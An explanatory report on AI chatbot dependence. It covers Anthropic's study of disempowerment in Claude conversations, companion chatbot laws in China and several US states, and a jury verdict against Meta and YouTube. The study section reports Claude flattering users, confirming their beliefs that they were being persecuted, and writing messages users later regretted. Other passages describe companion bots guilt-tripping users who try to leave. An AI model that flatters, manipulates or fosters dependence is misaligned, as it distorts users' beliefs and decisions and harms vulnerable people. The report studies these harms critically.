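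Protest under the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February, two weeks after the announcement. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it.

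## Anthropic's measure of disempowerment

OpenAI looks for users whose attachment to ChatGPT damages the rest of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) instead looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It used the term for cases where a conversation could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or having done something they would not stand by. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic.

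### Three conditions and a forest

In the study's terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgments do not reflect their own values
- their actions do not fit their values

The word "situationally" matters because the measure does not depend on how fortunate a person is. Someone who wants close friends but lives far from anyone suitable is not disempowered if she sees her position clearly and acts on what she cares about.

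Sharma and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but come under pressure during the conversation to accept, against her own beliefs, that economic needs should override the environment. Or she might know the facts and value the forest, but run short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment, which then misstates her position. The first two errors could equally push her towards protecting the forest, so the test does not favour either side.

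The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think people have to discover their own. On this view, a chatbot that replaced a user's judgment with a wiser one would still risk disempowering her, so training Claude to hold good values and pass them on would not solve the problem.

### Losing a skill and deferring to others

A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after she gets GPS has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants, so Sharma and colleagues do not count her loss as disempowerment. They would count it only if the skill were integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters or acting on it. They treat deference similarly. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. Deference can make harm more likely, especially without informed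 consent, but it is harmful only if it leads to one of the three conditions.

The rating instructions apply this strictly. If a student hands in a science essay that the chatbot wrote, her conversation scores "none" for distorted action, but an ethics essay scores "mild" because the subject involves her values. She has cheated equally in both cases and may have learned equally little.

Purely technical help with code also scores "none". A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, did not understand why it was left out. The reason is probably that most code expresses nobody's values. That reasoning fits the sailor's GPS, but it fits less well for the young programmer in an earlier survey who noticed his coding getting worse. If he loses the ability to read code, he can no longer tell whether the chatbot's claims about it are true,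 and accurate belief is one of the three conditions.

### Four levels of reliance

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it with the position of a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients understand about their own health. That creates the potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest, as the patient sees it.

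The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. They classed reliance as an "amplifying factor", a condition that may make disempowerment more likely but is not itself disempowerment. The other amplifying factors are emotional attachment to the AI, treating it as an authority, and vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation. Each factor has four levels.

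| Level of reliance | Definition | Example based on the rating instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the person functions normally without it | Someone who gets help with a task and has other resources |
| Mild | Habitual checking or discomfort without the AI, but normal functioning | A medical student who now finds it strange to study alone |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning and distress without the AI, which the person consults about most problems | Someone who returns three times in a day about a conflict with his boss |
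| Severe | Inability to function without the AI | Someone who no longer trusts herself to choose her lunch |

The instructions have the rating model assess what happens when the AI is unavailable. A person who copes scores "none", however long or frequent the conversations. This is a better criterion than hours of use, but it is hard to apply to a transcript, which records only times when the AI was available. Any information about other times has to come from the user.

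"None" is therefore the least certain rating. A user who copes well without Claude and one who panics but never mentions it may produce identical transcripts. A mild rating can depend on a passing remark, and people exaggerate when they thank someone for help. At the moderate level, a transcript can show that a user keeps returning to the same worry, but not whether they have stopped turning to friends. Severe reliance is often easier to see, because a user may ask in one sitting whether to get up, what to wear and what to eat, or refuse every suggestion of human help. But "I can't function without you" may still be a figure of speech.

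Ana would probably score "mild" for reliance in the first weeks after her break-up if she mentioned feeling on edge during the outage. After eight months, when her habit is doing her far more harm, she could score "none" on a night when she talked only about her former partner.

Reliance can itself count as harm when the user expresses regret about it. The researchers also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, meaning signs that the harm had already happened. Their instructions for distorted actions include regret about using the AI, as when a user tells it, "I've become too reliant on you for decisions." Ana would qualify if she wrote that she kept coming back against her better judgment. But the rating model checked for such regret only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe for potential distortion. If Claude had listened and given her sensible advice, her regret could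 have gone unrecorded.

### Searching the conversations

The sample came from ordinary users of the Claude.ai website and app between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical work, or in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on all seven scales and summarized them. The software grouped similar summaries, so the researchers read descriptions of groups rather than individual conversations.

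In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for potential distortion. The published rates therefore leave out some cases.

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives approximate rates at each level:

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
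| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

In the study, 0.076% of conversations were rated severe for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. These are counts of conversations, not people, so one troubled person who talks to Claude every night could account for many of them.

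About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

### What the flagged conversations contained

In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude told users that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or that the users themselves were prophets. It seldom invented these stories. Users usually brought a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. In other conversations, it called someone's partner a narcissist after hearing one side, or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

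People with severe reliance asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no effective support from other people. Most users had some support, but with gaps, and a smaller number had plenty, so isolation does not explain every case.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and most of them still held it. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done under Claude's influence, typically sending a message it had drafted. A typical remark was "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, since many people who regret such a message never go back to tell Claude.

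Potential distortion and signs of actual harm both became more common as reliance increased. As with the ChatGPT questionnaires, part of this link comes from overlapping definitions. The instructions for severe reliance and for severely distorted action both describe a person who cannot make basic daily decisions without asking the AI.

### How reliable the ratings are

Sharma and colleagues checked the rating model against one person's labels for 50 conversations, or 350 ratings across seven scales. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the person's. The model chose exactly the same level 74% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because random picks would meet it at least half the time, and rating every conversation "mild" would miss only the severe ones.

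A one-level error matters a great deal because the headline figures depend on separating "severe" from "moderate". The check also used only one human rater, so it does not show how often two careful people would agree.

False alarms could also inflate the figures, as they could OpenAI's. A LessWrong reader suspected that the false-alarm rate might be higher than the rate of severe cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, the errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% reported for distorted beliefs. A check on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, could not detect an error rate that low.

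The ratings for authority contain visible mistakes. "Severe" ratings were more than twice as common as "moderate" ones, which is odd for a scale of severity. In many of the flagged conversations, users had told Claude to call them "master", the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Sharma and colleagues report this error and say that their method shows broad patterns, not precise rates.

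### Whose values, and whose judge

The rating instructions have to use visible behaviour as a substitute for values, but behaviour doesn't always reflect values. A man who finds words difficult might ask Claude for a message ending a relationship, recognise exactly what he meant when he reads it, and send it unchanged. Under the instructions, this would probably count as moderate or severe if he did it often. In one group of about 50 cases rated moderate, people had Claude write complete news articles for social media platforms and told it to evade software that detects AI writing. This may be wrong, but nothing in the description suggests that the users were acting against their own values.

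Sharma and colleagues answer that they measured the potential for disempowerment, and that regret can reveal values the text doesn't otherwise show. Regret is a useful but imperfect sign, since someone may regret an honest message only because it turned out badly. The model's instructions exclude such cases, but a short, upset remark will often fit either reading.

The study also used Claude to judge Claude, so if Anthropic's models share a habit of sounding too certain, the rating model might not flag it. The results were not flattering to Anthropic, which counts against a simple bias in its favour, but they would not reveal a shared blind spot. The researchers published their full instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots.

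Anthropic has since let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, use one of its tools to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It limited its right to review their work to matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. The groups chose the research questions, but Claude still reads the conversations and answers those questions, according to Anthropic's description of the tool. Human raters from outside the company would be a stronger check, though users would have to consent to strangers reading their conversations.

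### Why users approved

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% of the feedback was positive overall, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This pattern held across all subjects.

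This suggests a danger in training a chatbot to please its users. Developers often use a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would rate more highly. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the program's highest-scored reply from up to 32 options did not change the share of disempowering replies much. On this evidence, ordinary training would neither make the problem much worse nor remove it.

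Approval can also have a more benign explanation, and Sharma and colleagues accept that it might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A woman exhausted by a divorce may want to be told what to write to her lawyer, and may be just as glad of it a year later. A man who enjoys hearing that his enemies are monsters might give the same thumbs up. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask whether each still approved after thinking it over.

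Anthropic includes regret in its definition of a distorted action, which nearly guarantees the finding emphasised in its summary, that approval fell below average when people had acted on Claude's output and regretted it. The frequency of regret is more informative. At a rate of 0.018%, it appeared in about 270 conversations, compared with some 13,000 that had moderate or severe potential to distort actions, or about one in fifty. The true share could be much higher, because regret often comes after the conversation ends.

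Flagged conversations also became more common in the feedback data over the year, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not say why. New models may have contributed, people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### From single conversations to sustained use

Anthropic's next study examined Claude's behaviour, which a transcript shows much more directly than a user's values. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and, where people asked for personal guidance, looked for sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that the facts do not justify. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the rates on his blog as 9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 with data on relationship guidance, and the model's sycophancy rate on that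 subject was half the previous version's.

Less flattery from Claude should mean fewer false beliefs among users, but it would do less for someone who wants Claude to make every decision, because honest advice can be just as easy to depend on. Anthropic had concluded in January that reducing sycophancy was necessary but not sufficient, since users were often "voluntarily ceding" their judgment.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper from August that cites the January study, explains why checking single answers is not enough. An adviser that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its earlier answers help cause this. A pre-launch test could find that no single answer does much harm, yet the same answers might have far more effect on a user who has stopped checking.

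Anthropic accepts much of this. It says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it proposes studying users instead of isolated conversations. For Ana, that would mean linking eight months of late-night conversations. This would show her reliance much more clearly, but the company would have to know far more about her.

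## Laws on companion chatbots in China and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to look for in their users' conversations and what to do about it. Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, AI services built for ongoing emotional or social conversation. New York's law took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's on 15 July 2026. Of the three, only China's forbids companies from making adults emotionally dependent.

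### Which services the Chinese rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 applies the Measures to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, study tools and scientific research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

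That condition matters for Ana, the programmer who uses one chatbot for code by day and to talk about her break-up at night. If she lived in China, the chatbot would be excluded as a work assistant during the day but would arguably count as a companion at night. The Measures set no threshold for how much emotional conversation makes a work assistant a companion.

Part of the evidence for the rules concerns children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. More than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. This is worrying, but a teenager might give that answer after a bad week at school, and the survey did not cover adults, whom most of the rules also protect.

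### What providers must do about dependence

In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 8 bans excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), also combines these elements, so a regulator may have to show all of them. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* treats damage to relationships as an alternative ground. The difference would matter for a widower with no friends or family left, because a flattering chatbot could make him dependent without damaging any relationship.

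Article 10 forbids providers to make it their goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Few companies would write such a goal down. A company that aimed only for longer conversations might make users dependent without breaching Article 10, although it could still breach Article 8.

Under Article 18, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user must remind them, by a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that AI generated the conversation. The provider must also remind every user, after each two hours of continuous use, to watch the time.

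Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that people who confuse virtual and real relationships should see the pop-up message "This is a machine, not a real person." The message may help someone who is confused, but it is an odd remedy for people who already know they are talking to a program. Ana has known this since the first evening, and most of the people who protested at the loss of GPT-4o knew it too.

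Article 19 may help her more. It requires a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids continuing the conversation to hold them back. The provider can comply without first deciding whether the user is dependent. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules by a researcher at Fudan University, cites a Harvard Business School study in which some companion chatbots responded to goodbyes by making users feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss.

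The rules for children depend mostly on age. Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for all minors, and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other service of this kind. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and guardian controls.

The Measures also require a provider to assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service, adds related features, or reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have done this. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider handles crises, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for dependence.

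Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. Losing the service would hurt the largest companies far more than the fine.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

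The regulator had published its draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January. The table lists the differences relevant to dependence.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Services that damage social relationships; "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions (Art. 7) | Excessive catering that induces dependence or addiction and damages real relationships; psychological manipulation that leads to unreasonable decisions and harms users' rights (Art. 8) | Names dependence, but adds conditions |
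| Banned aims | Replacing social contact or inducing addiction as a *design* goal (Art. 9) | The same as a *service* goal (Art. 10) | Little |
| Checking users | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence; intervene in cases of extreme emotion and addiction (Art. 11) | Identify safety risks; respond to extreme emotion, danger to life and major financial loss (Art. 13) | Assessment of dependence dropped |
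| Pop-up about AI | On signs of excessive dependence, at first use and at each new login (Art. 16) | On signs of excessive dependence (Art. 18) | Fewer occasions |
| Two-hour notice | Tell the user to pause (Art. 17) | Tell the user to watch the time (Art. 18) | Softer |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | No virtual partners or relatives (Art. 14) | Stricter |
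| Older people | No imitation of their relatives (Art. 13) | Guidance and risk warnings (Art. 15) | Ban dropped |
| Cutting people off | Restrict or end service to a *user* who presents a major safety risk, and tell the authorities (Art. 23) | Restrict or suspend a *service* that presents one, and keep records (Art. 24) | Duty moved from user to service |
| Fines | None (Art. 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) | Stricter |

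Neither the draft nor the final version of China's rules defines dependence or addiction, though both define the services they cover. They don't list the signs of dependence or say how many must be present, how long they must last or how much harm they must cause. For gaming, by comparison, psychiatrists had a list of nine symptoms and argued for years over whether five was the right threshold. Article 6 of the final version provides for work on standards, which may supply these criteria, but for now each company has to decide what counts as excessive dependence.

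The most important deletion from the draft is the duty to assess how dependent users are. Providers would have had to monitor the emotional state of everyone who confided in their chatbots, which is a great deal of surveillance for the sake of a minority, and no accepted test existed. Singer and Sheehan (2026) had warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens, and this duty was surely one of the heavier ones.

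The deletion also weakened the pop-up rule, which applies only when a provider finds signs of dependence. Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but a company that looks for it less will find less and owe fewer warnings. British gambling firms cannot cut back on monitoring in this way, because their licences require them to monitor every customer from the day the account opens.

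### What the companies did in July

The biggest platforms acted before the rules took effect. Just Security reports that Tencent's Yuanbao removed its user-built personas on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, gave notice in early July and removed theirs around 15 July. All three kept their general assistants. Someone who chatted with an invented character for ten minutes a week lost it, while Ana, who never gave her chatbot a character, could have kept talking to it every night.

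Some users of the social platform Rednote mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing, with ten days' notice, a companion they saw as a lover. Some parents were relieved. The final rules do not forbid adults from talking to an imitation of a dead husband, and the regulator had dropped the one draft clause that came close, the ban for older people. The closures therefore went further than the rules required. The companies may have judged that removing the feature was safer than working out which users were too attached.

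ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its companion app. According to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security, Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. But under its privacy policy of 15 July, the app only "may" require proof of age, and a child can register with an adult's identity or phone number. Smaller companion apps kept running, so some displaced users may have moved to companies that regulators watch less closely.

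In June 2025, a year before the Measures applied, regulators summoned the company behind the chat app 筑梦岛 after the app had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. The ban on virtual intimate relationships for minors does far more to address cases like hers than to relieve loneliness among adults. In a South China Morning Post column, *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who turn to AI for social comfort.

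### What Chinese legal scholars want changed

Dong and Wang (2026), both of Xiamen University, support the Measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* but think them imprecise. They first object that "emotional interaction" is too abstract, so regulators could include harmless services and spread their attention too thinly. They suggest looking at whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the system adapts to one particular user, whether it goes beyond the task to offer comfort or company, and whether its main purpose is a relationship. A service need not have all four features. Ana's evenings would meet the first three criteria but probably not the last, because the same program mainly writes code.

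Dong and Wang also object that the rules sort people by age alone. An adult with a serious mental illness gets the same protection as any other adult, although Dong and Wang think such people are especially prone to confusion and emotional dependence. They propose a risk test, modelled on the checks that financial firms make before selling risky products. Providers would run the test before a user could open an immersive feature such as a customised partner, and again when the user's behaviour changed markedly. Users could challenge the result, submit medical evidence and ask for a human review.

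The right to challenge is an improvement on the Measures, which give users a general complaints channel but no specific way to contest a finding of dependence. The rest of the proposal would raise the stakes for users considerably. Dong and Wang say that the test is not a diagnosis and should not normally exclude anyone. But they would also require providers to get a contact person's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem, and to limit or close immersive features for high-risk users who lack a guardian or other support. If a depressed woman's contact person were her sister, she would have to tell her sister about the chatbot or go without it, even if she wanted to keep it private. Dong and Wang describe the contact person as an aid to decisions and not a barrier to access, which is hard to reconcile with a consent requirement.

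### New York and California

The American laws have different aims. California's law is meant to address the risk of emotional manipulation, particularly in chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) analysis. New York's law also focuses on suicide, and on making sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The table draws on the accounts of both laws by Xin and by Dong and Wang.

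| | China | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a service under the law | It imitates a person and offers continuing emotional interaction | It remembers the user, raises emotional matters unprompted and keeps up a personal dialogue | It can respond like a human and sustain a relationship over several conversations |
| Notices to adults | That this is AI; the time, every two hours; a pop-up on signs of excessive dependence | That this is not a human, at the start and every three hours | That this is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled |
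| What triggers a response to a user | Signs of dependence, extreme emotion, danger to life, major financial loss | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Reports | Safety assessments, which provincial regulators review each year | None | Crisis referrals and safety protocols, yearly from 1 July 2027 |
| Who can act | Regulators | The state attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone whom a violation has injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

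On one of her later nights, Ana uses her chatbot from eleven until three. If China's law covered it, she would get a reminder of the time at one and another at three, and perhaps a pop-up. Under New York's law, the chatbot would tell her at eleven and again at two that it is not human. Under California's law, she would see no notice, because she was never misled into thinking it was human.

New York's law might not cover her chatbot, because it exempts systems that a company designs and markets mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California's law exempts customer service bots, some game characters and simple voice assistants. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that the California law's definition of a companion chatbot includes systems merely capable of emotional or relational interaction, so it could well cover a general assistant.

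California gives injured people the strongest remedy of the three because its law, SB 243, lets users sue, which New York's companion law does not. But users can sue only over a breach of the duties in SB 243, and the law contains no duty to avoid making adults dependent. If Ana lost her job after eight months of late nights, she would have to rely on general liability law, because her injury would not result from a violation of SB 243.

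The reports have a similar gap. Those sent to California's Office of Suicide Prevention will show how often chatbots refer people to crisis services, but not how many users cannot stop using the chatbots. The Chinese assessments are slightly more informative on this because they include hours of use.

### The clause that California dropped

SB 243 originally addressed addictive design. According to Xin, the version Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was not enough evidence of chatbot addiction to justify government intervention, and the clause was removed. A requirement for independent audits, which the state's Chamber of Commerce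 and technology trade groups opposed, was also removed.

The objection about evidence, which Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues raised against the questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, is strong against any law that treats users as addicts. It is weaker against this clause, which restricted a technique. An inspector could check whether a chatbot gave out rewards at random without examining any teenagers. The case for the clause rested on whether it is fair to use unpredictable rewards on children, and a person can think it unfair without believing in chatbot addiction.

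### The state laws of 2026

In March 2026, Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws that are closer to the original version of SB 243. The laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes them as a new generation that also covers design and techniques for increasing engagement. Just Security reports that, for minors, they restrict manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user had abandoned it.

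MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon operators must also stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. The rule concerns the chatbot's behaviour, so a message such as "I'll be so lonely without you" might well break it, whether or not the child who received it was attached to the chatbot.

Washington's legislature found in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) that minors' use of companion chatbots may lead to emotional dependency. The finding gives a reason for the law but no way to recognise dependency. Injured people in Washington can sue under the state's consumer protection law, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that a court may increase their damages up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Oregon goes further by setting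 statutory damages, so plaintiffs do not have to prove an exact loss.

States are adopting reminder requirements faster than limits on design. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states that require reminders. Five, including New York and Colorado, require one every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

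The U.S. Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. It also found no American statute for adults that resembles China's ban on inducing dependence. American lawmakers who have dealt with dependence have restricted what chatbots do to minors, but have not set a test for when a person is dependent.

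### Rational choosers and people in relationships

Xin interprets these differences as philosophical. In this account, American law treats the chatbot as a neutral tool and the user as a rational adult who decides how close to get and bears the consequences. The state regulates procedure, making sure users know the chatbot is a machine, and intervenes only when there is a risk of suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable people who belong to families and communities, so it regulates the relationship itself, with rules on matters ranging from training data to contacting a relative.

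The American half of Xin's comparison fits what New York and California require for adults, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why. Padilla did not start from neutrality, and the bill lost its clause on addictive design because of a dispute over evidence and its audits because industry opposed them. Xin acknowledges the commercial pressure, and adds that American court decisions protecting computer code and platforms' editorial choices as speech make design harder to regulate. The laws in Oregon and Washington, which Xin does not cover, do regulate the relationship when the user is a child.

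The Chinese half of Xin's comparison relies on the December draft. Xin's examples of active protection included a ban on imitating older people's relatives, a duty to have a human take over conversations about suicide, and a graded response that began with intervention for addiction. None of these survived in that form. A dependent adult now gets a message that the chatbot is a machine, which is the procedural remedy that New York gives everyone.

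The final Measures still forbid providers to induce dependence in users of any age and still require assessments when a service launches. They also require providers to notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, which no American law in this comparison does. China regulates companies much more actively than New York or California does, but because it dropped the duty to assess dependence, its rules on dependent adults are almost as light as theirs.

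In an August interview, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Xin said that the limits of platform intervention still needed defining, and that regulators would have to keep working out how to protect users without overriding their autonomy.

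## The Los Angeles verdict on social media

People not protected by a companion chatbot law can still sue a company for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. On 25 March 2026, a 20-year-old Californian won $6 million in a negligence suit against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She said she had become addicted to both platforms as a child. The jury found that the companies had harmed her, and it did not have to decide whether she had an addiction or any other disorder.

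### A childhood online

Court papers call her K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. She started watching YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), or at nine, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Instagram's minimum age is 13. Kaley told the jury that she was on social media "all day long", ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts, and found it hard to concentrate in class. She posted hundreds of selfies, many altered with beauty filters. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

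Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, blamed the design of the companies' products. He pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and the filters, and called the result "the engineering of addiction". Kaley had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

Meta replied that her troubles had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since the feature launched in 2020.

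Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that social media is not "clinically addictive", as Fortune (2026) reported. He had some support, since neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 lists social media use as a disorder. According to Scientific American, the American Academy of Pediatrics also says that use can be worrying without being an addiction, for example when it leads a child to struggle at school. Researchers often call such use problematic. But Mosseri's distinction did little for Meta, because the jurors did not have to decide whether "addictive" or "problematic" was the right word.

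### Seven questions about each company

The jurors' answers appear in Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the matching *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Both contain the same questions, in substance:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or running its platform?
2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was probably dangerous for minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
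4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

A yes to either question 2 or question 7 was enough for the jury to award damages. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. At least nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and the same ten agreed on all of them.

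None of the questions mentions addiction or a disorder. A juror who doubted that Kaley was ever addicted could still have answered yes to all of them if he thought careless design had kept her comparing her face with other people's, and one who was sure of her addiction could have answered no if he thought a careful company would have built the same product.

A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, as a lawyer's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) explains. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist whose brakes have failed, the speed and the brakes may both be substantial factors in the injury. Kaley's lawyers had to prove that Instagram's design was a substantial factor in her troubles, but not rule out every other cause. So Meta could not win just by showing that she had an unhappy home.

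The jury set her losses at $3 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of them and YouTube for 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the one used in the rest of the case. The jury added $3 million in punitive damages for this conduct, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

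The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* listed only two parties, Meta and YouTube, and required their shares to add up to 100%. It had no line for assigning a share to Kaley's family, so the 70% and 30% do not mean that the two platforms caused all of her problems.

### What twelve people could know about one girl

Nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared if she had grown up without Instagram. Researchers deal with this problem by comparing many people, preferably after assigning them to groups at random, but the jurors had only two accounts of one person's life. Abuse at home could explain depression on its own, and the evidence was not enough to measure how much the abuse and the app had each contributed.

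Some of the companies' evidence was weaker than it sounds. A therapist who never asked about Instagram would have had nothing to write about it. The figure of one minute a day covers only Shorts, and Kaley had been watching YouTube for about eight years before Shorts existed. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that Shorts' endless feed hooked her.

The jurors may also have felt sorry for her. Lanier ended his questioning of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, by unrolling a 35-foot collage of her selfies. The jurors already knew how badly things had gone for her, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This bias matters most for question 3, which concerns what the companies should have known beforehand.

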